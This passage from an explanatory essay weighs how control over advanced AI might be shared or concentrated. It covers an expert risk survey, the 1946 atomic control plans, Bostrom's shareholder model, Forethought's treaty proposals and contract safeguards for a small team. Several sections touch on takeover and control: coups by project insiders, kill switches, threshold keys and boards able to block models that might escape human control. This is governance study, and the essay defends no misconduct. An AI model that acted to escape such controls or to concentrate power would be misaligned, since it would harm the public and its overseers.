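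One reader replied to Kokotajlo that openness would not help much, because the government would take over any developer that tried to let the public decide. They added that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. Both points are serious, but a public that knows a technology exists can at least put pressure on the people who control it, as Leo Szilard and his colleagues did when they made Congress reopen its hearings on atomic energy.

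### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163.

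One risk was "power centralization". The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years, first if governments and companies carried on as they were, and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions | Experts naming it a top-three concern |
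|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

The 18% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. It is broader than the probability of an AI-enabled coup, because the study's definition of power centralization also included an unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality. Its definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, the worldwide collapse of democracy, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold below the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI in October 2025.

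The experts may also be more worried than their colleagues. Some volunteered for the study, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Roughly four in five of the experts came from Europe or North America. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, though the top risks are close together. The study at least shows that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond the few dozen people who, by 80,000 Hours' count, work on its extreme form.

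The experts expected an 11% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. One explained that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". If that is right, safer models alone will not solve the problem, because even a model that works perfectly does what its owner wants.

### Reasons to prefer fewer hands

Wide access to a dangerous technology could be worse than concentrated control. If AI can help somebody design a virus, a thousand developers give terrorists more chances than one does. Defence may not keep up, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single controller would reduce this danger.

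Power can be shared without giving everyone the same access. A developer can sell ordinary services to the public, block requests for help with weapons, and let auditors and legislators examine its most capable systems. These safeguards are imperfect, and they stop working once anyone can download and modify the model. The risk of misuse is therefore a good reason to restrict a few capabilities, but it does little to justify letting one group control the rest.

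Rivalry can also make developers hurry and neglect safety. A project without competitors could stop when a test went badly, but the hope of becoming that project is part of what makes rivals hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with two states that choose whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each state has a reason to race against a rival that holds back. That reason disappears if racing alone is worth only 3, because a decisive advantage is less likely than people thought. The numbers are invented, but in this example making it less valuable to come first can reduce the haste without anyone having to win.

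A defender of state control might add that law usually restrains governments, even though they already have armies and nuclear weapons. The Anthropic case gives this view some support, because one judge ruled against the government less than six months after the company sued. But if AI progress became ten times faster, that period would contain more than four years of progress at today's rate. Courts also rely on officials to obey their orders, so they would be weaker if those officials were AI systems that answered to one person. Stronger government oversight would make it harder for a company to seize power but, as 80,000 Hours notes, could make it easier for an official to do so.

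The best evidence against extreme concentration in the near term is that several companies remain close together at the frontier, with open-weight models only months behind. Competition gives customers a choice and makes a secret monopoly difficult. Chan and colleagues agree that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. But relying entirely on this would be a mistake. A fast acceleration could widen the gap, and automating the work of soldiers and other workers could weaken most people's influence even if five companies shared the market.

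### One Western project or several

Some proposals would merge the AI projects of the United States and its allies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a merged project with several separate ones.

| Consideration | With one project | With several projects | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western companies | No outside competitors, though internal teams might still race | Companies may cut corners, but also compete on safety and scrutinise each other | Towards one, perhaps only slightly |
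| Racing with China | Pooled computing could extend the American lead, but China might merge its projects too | Smaller projects might innovate faster and seem less threatening | Unclear |
| Protecting models from theft | Fewer systems to guard and more government help, but a more tempting target | More systems to guard, though the government could help protect each one | Unclear |
| Power concentration | One organisation, closer to the government and with less reason to sell its best services | Rivals that can expose wrongdoing and sell advanced AI to everyone else | Towards several |

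It is unclear how concentrating control would affect the race with China. A longer American lead could let the United States slow down for safety at a critical moment. But pausing might be politically harder if the government had merged American companies to beat China. China might also try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad" because of power concentration, but stresses its uncertainty. The government could try to reduce this risk by giving the project an independent board, limiting its political lobbying, and letting many companies sell services based on its models. Forethought replies that the project could abandon such rules once it became very powerful. Separate companies have to sell good products to survive, so their incentive to share access is harder to remove.

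That reply is persuasive as long as the companies stay separate and roughly equal. If one pulled far ahead, the West would have a single leading project anyway, but without the public board or the limits on lobbying. Forethought acknowledges that the extra danger of merging depends on how concentrated power would become without a merger.

Forethought's later preference for a government-led project applies only if the first AGI project is going to become a world government, so it does not contradict this conclusion. If that outcome can still be avoided, keeping several projects may help avoid it.

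A merger of all the West's AI companies would also leave the 40-person team without competing bidders at home. The team would have to accept the merged project's terms, try to grow alone, or look abroad if export controls allowed it.

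## Ways to divide control

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give an international body control of the means of making them. The proposal failed, but few first movers have offered to share so much. More recent proposals would divide control of AI among shareholders, governments or safety officials, and a small team could write some of these protections into an ordinary contract.

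### What the 1946 plan would have pooled

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Its consultants, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished a plan in March. They doubted that inspectors could enforce a ban on bombs while each country ran its own uranium mines and plants, because the same plants can serve peaceful and military purposes.

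*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the refineries, large reactors and separation plants, hold the stockpiles, and study atomic explosives. Countries could operate small research reactors under licence, and later some power stations, using material "denatured" to prevent its use in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such denaturing is not technically possible, though people believed it was at the time.

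Under this plan, any uranium mine outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its owner intended. Inspectors would only have to find the mine, which is much easier than proving that somebody is misusing a legal one.

The Authority would have had no army to protect its plants, so the consultants wanted to spread them among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that the country would then need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war. In the compliance condition, spreading the plants reduces s, the immediate gain from seizing control. The consultants did not settle who would pay for the Authority at the start.

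### Why the negotiations failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. It left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added punishments for violators. The five great powers could normally veto any punishment in the UN Security Council, but Baruch insisted on an exception for atomic energy. In his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the control system was working.

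The order of these steps favoured the Americans. The plan began with a survey of uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources while the United States kept its bombs. The Americans could then have withdrawn without losing much, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that his government was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, their resources and their scientific progress, before it decided whether to go on playing.

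The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, according to a contemporary newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

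Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it up, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Inspections would have been difficult even with goodwill, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed to American bomber crews where the Soviet plants were.

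The 40-person team would be in the Soviet position if it taught its whole method long before the other party had to keep its promise. It would do better to divide the deal into stages where each side gives up something of similar value, so that either could stop without losing everything.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks ordinary company law might work better than a new international body. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the company that develops AGI. The model can include several competing companies, but its most detailed example has one, AGI Corp, based in the United States.

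Shareholders would elect AGI Corp's directors. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The American government could still block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

The case for this model is mostly practical. Large AI companies already have outside shareholders, so it requires no new kind of organisation or treaty. Private investors would supply much of the money, and current executives and shareholders would be more likely to accept it than nationalisation. Bostrom expects influential shareholders to defend the company against seizure, and compares them to the prominent local families whom multinationals bring in as co-investors in countries with unreliable courts. Kennecott's allies similarly protected its compensation when Chile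 nationalised its mines.

AGI Corp could also keep some data centres abroad and give foreign governments a way to switch off those in the United States. Suppose nine countries each hold a digital key and regularly send a signal to the data centres, which run only while they receive at least four signals. Any six countries could then stop them by withholding their signals, but no country could do so alone. If this worked, it would protect investors better than a promise. But the American government blacklisted Anthropic over two contract terms, so it seems unlikely to let other countries switch off computers that its army uses.

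One objection is that rich people could buy more influence. Bostrom responds by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient is about 0.89 for global wealth and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. If the US government owned the project and every American had an equal say, the coefficient for influence would be about 0.96, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have no say.

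That is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a national project would be fairer to the world, but it applies only if all shares have equal votes. In Bostrom's example, some shares can carry 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and every other share had one, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says these numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely. Even so, a few people could control a company with millions of shareholders.

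Owning shares also might not stop rival states from building their own AGI. Bostrom accepts this, but argues that they would have even more reason to build one if an American government project excluded them.

### Forethought's international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes putting governments in charge. Its model is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation in which countries held shares and votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested and how much they used the system. Nine countries would found the AGI project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AGI and ban the largest training runs outside the project.

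The United States would hold 52% of the shares and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what rules the AI should follow, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block such a decision.

Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the condition about the founders. Companies may buy up to 23% of the shares but cannot vote. If they bought the full 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision by itself. The omission looks like a drafting slip, since Forethought intends the American share of the votes to be 52%, but a country joining the project would still want it fixed before signing.

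Other safeguards would make a takeover harder. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. This would protect a stored copy better than a running one, because a computer has to decrypt a model to use it. A rule would also require that the AI not be loyal to any single country or person.

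Forethought suggests that the smaller countries form a coalition before they approach the US government. They could offer money and talent, or threaten to withhold the equipment needed to make advanced chips. The treaty would be temporary, and its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Forethought tentatively considers this the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Its earlier objection to a single Western project also applies here, because members would give up their competing projects in return for votes. Only a small minority of the world's people live in the founding members, which Forethought admits is unjust to everyone else.

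### Limits on the leaders of a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make an American government project safer if one is ever created, without arguing for or against it. Several of the proposed features would limit the project's own leaders:

- A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse permission to train a large new model or use it inside the project. A supermajority would have to approve each major step.
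- Any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger could stop a training run. Keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board.
- Staff could challenge a decision through a representative without giving their names, and people outside their chain of command would hear the case.
- One team would estimate the risks, and different people would manage them. A separate audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules.
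- The project would prepare for an attempted coup by its own members, with plans that might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention.

The board could be set up like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from the same political party. If approving a new model required four of five votes, the president's party could not do it alone.

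The board could reject a model only on technical safety grounds, such as a risk that it would escape human control. It would have no say in how the government used an approved model, so it could not stop a president from using one to spy on opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the paper's scope. The plan for stopping a coup could also fail if the president, who commands the armed forces that would intervene, were one of the plotters.

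| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can veto | Who pays | How soon it could start | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Its managers, under UN supervision | Baruch allowed no veto over punishments | Unsettled | In stages, after a treaty | A major power refuses to join |
| Open global investment | Directors elected by shareholders | The host government can block products | Mostly private investors | Partly in place already | Founders or the host government take control |
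| Forethought's project | The United States, on most questions | Any four of the nine founders, on major ones | Members and other shareholders | Probably after a sudden political change | The United States takes over, or outsiders race ahead |
| Centralised American project | Government officials | The board, on technical safety | Mainly American taxpayers | The board needs an act of Congress | Leaders misuse a technically safe model |

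### Protections for an ordinary deal

The 40-person team cannot write a treaty, but it can ask for some of the same protections in a contract, such as a ban on selling its method to foreign armies.

The simplest change is to license the method to two companies instead of one. If one company breaks the ban, the team can stop supplying it with improvements and still earn money from the other. This works less well if both companies want the same foreign contract and press the team to drop the ban together.

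Someone also has to check for breaches. The team could appoint an independent auditor for a fixed term and have both companies pay the fees into a fund in advance, so that neither could stop paying after a bad report. The auditor would need to see customer lists and usage records, and to report to people outside the two companies.

A technical lock could make the ban harder to break. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and a sale to a foreign army requires three of them. If each has an independent 10% chance of approving a sale it should refuse, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.9%. Requiring all five keys would almost rule out a wrongful approval, but if each organisation also had a 10% chance of refusing a sale it should allow, 41% of proper sales would be blocked. Requiring three keys is therefore a reasonable compromise, provided the same government cannot put pressure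 on all five organisations. The lock also works only while the team or sealed hardware runs the method, because engineers who have learned it do not need a key.

Publishing the contract would let employees, journalists and legislators compare the companies' conduct with their promises. Secrecy made Britain's veto over the atomic bomb easy to override. The team could publish the contract without revealing how the method works. It might have to keep some customers' names confidential, but it could still publish the list of forbidden uses and say who can change it.

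Damages would not restore the team's control, so the team should also ask for a contractual right to seek a court order stopping a forbidden sale. The contract could give a public official or charity the same right, in case the counterparty hired or bought the team. Court cases are slow, so the contract could require a disputed sale to pause for 30 days while an arbitrator made a first decision. A defence ministry would probably want an exception for emergencies, and the team could accept one if the ministry had to explain each use afterwards.

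The licence could expire after two years, so the companies would have to negotiate a renewal with the team. They would probably pay less for a short licence, and they might refuse to build factories that depended on renewal. The team's veto should expire too, or pass to a public body after several years, since nobody elected the team.

### A secret exclusive deal or a published one

These protections take time to negotiate, and each new participant may leak. Suppose the team has a twelve-month lead and could make a secret exclusive deal with one company in four months. A published deal with two companies, an auditor and a public trustee would take seven. If each outside organisation has a 3% chance each month of revealing that the method exists, the chance of a leak during the talks is about 11% for the secret deal and 57% for the published one.

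The published deal would also earn the team less. In the earlier example, the method was worth 100 to one company that had it alone and 30 each to two companies that shared it. If the team had no other income and split the gains equally with each company, it would get 50 from the exclusive deal and a total of 30 from the shared one.

With the published deal, the team loses three months and 20 in income and runs a much higher risk of leaks, but it gains a second customer and outsiders who can notice a broken promise. The secret deal is better if the team mainly wants money, but the published deal is probably better for keeping lasting control over the method's use, unless the team's lead is so short that rivals would catch up before the talks ended.

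The team could sign a simple one-year contract with the first company in about six weeks. The team would keep running the method on its own machines and give the company only the results. The contract would require the company to accept a second customer, an auditor and published terms by a fixed date. Involving only one outsider for those six weeks lowers the chance of an early leak to about 4%, though it rises again as the others join.

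The first company would then have an incentive to delay the others, because it would be the only customer until they joined. The licence should therefore end automatically if the others have not joined by the deadline. That threat is believable only if the team can survive without the company's money, so the team should save part of the first payment. If the deal is with a government, the team may also need permission to publish the terms or bring in a foreign partner.

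### Publishing the method

The team could avoid choosing a counterparty by publishing everything. It could do this in an afternoon, at almost no cost, and no company could then keep the basic method to itself. Publication would also generally prevent others from patenting what the team had disclosed, though they could still patent their own improvements. But once the team had published, nobody could veto a use or take the information back.

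Information is hard to withdraw once it is published, as the American government learned after it released the Smyth Report, an official account of how scientists had developed the atomic bomb, in August 1945. General Groves supported publication, partly to justify the project's cost, and thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors, called poisoning. Groves had the passage removed from the second edition, but Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the change.

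Anyone could read the Smyth Report, but few countries could afford to act on it. The Soviet Union could because it had scientists, factories and a government willing to spend enormous sums on a bomb. The team's method would be cheaper to use, but large organisations would still gain the most. Cutting the cost of a job from $1,000 to $10 would save $990 million a year for a company that does a million jobs, and $99,000 for a clinic that does 100. If the method also needed a large data centre, the clinic would have to buy the service from a company that owned one.

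Publishing the method makes more sense if many people can afford to use it and it would be hard to use for serious harm. A short lead is another reason to publish, because secrecy would delay the method's spread by only a few months. But if the method could help somebody make a weapon, even a few months might be valuable, because other people could use that time to prepare a defence.

The team could also give a sealed copy of the method to a trustee, who would publish it after three years. This would limit how long any company could keep the method to itself and give the team time to look for dangers. The trustee would need the power to cancel publication if the team found a serious danger, but that power would give the companies a reason to exaggerate dangers to protect their monopoly.
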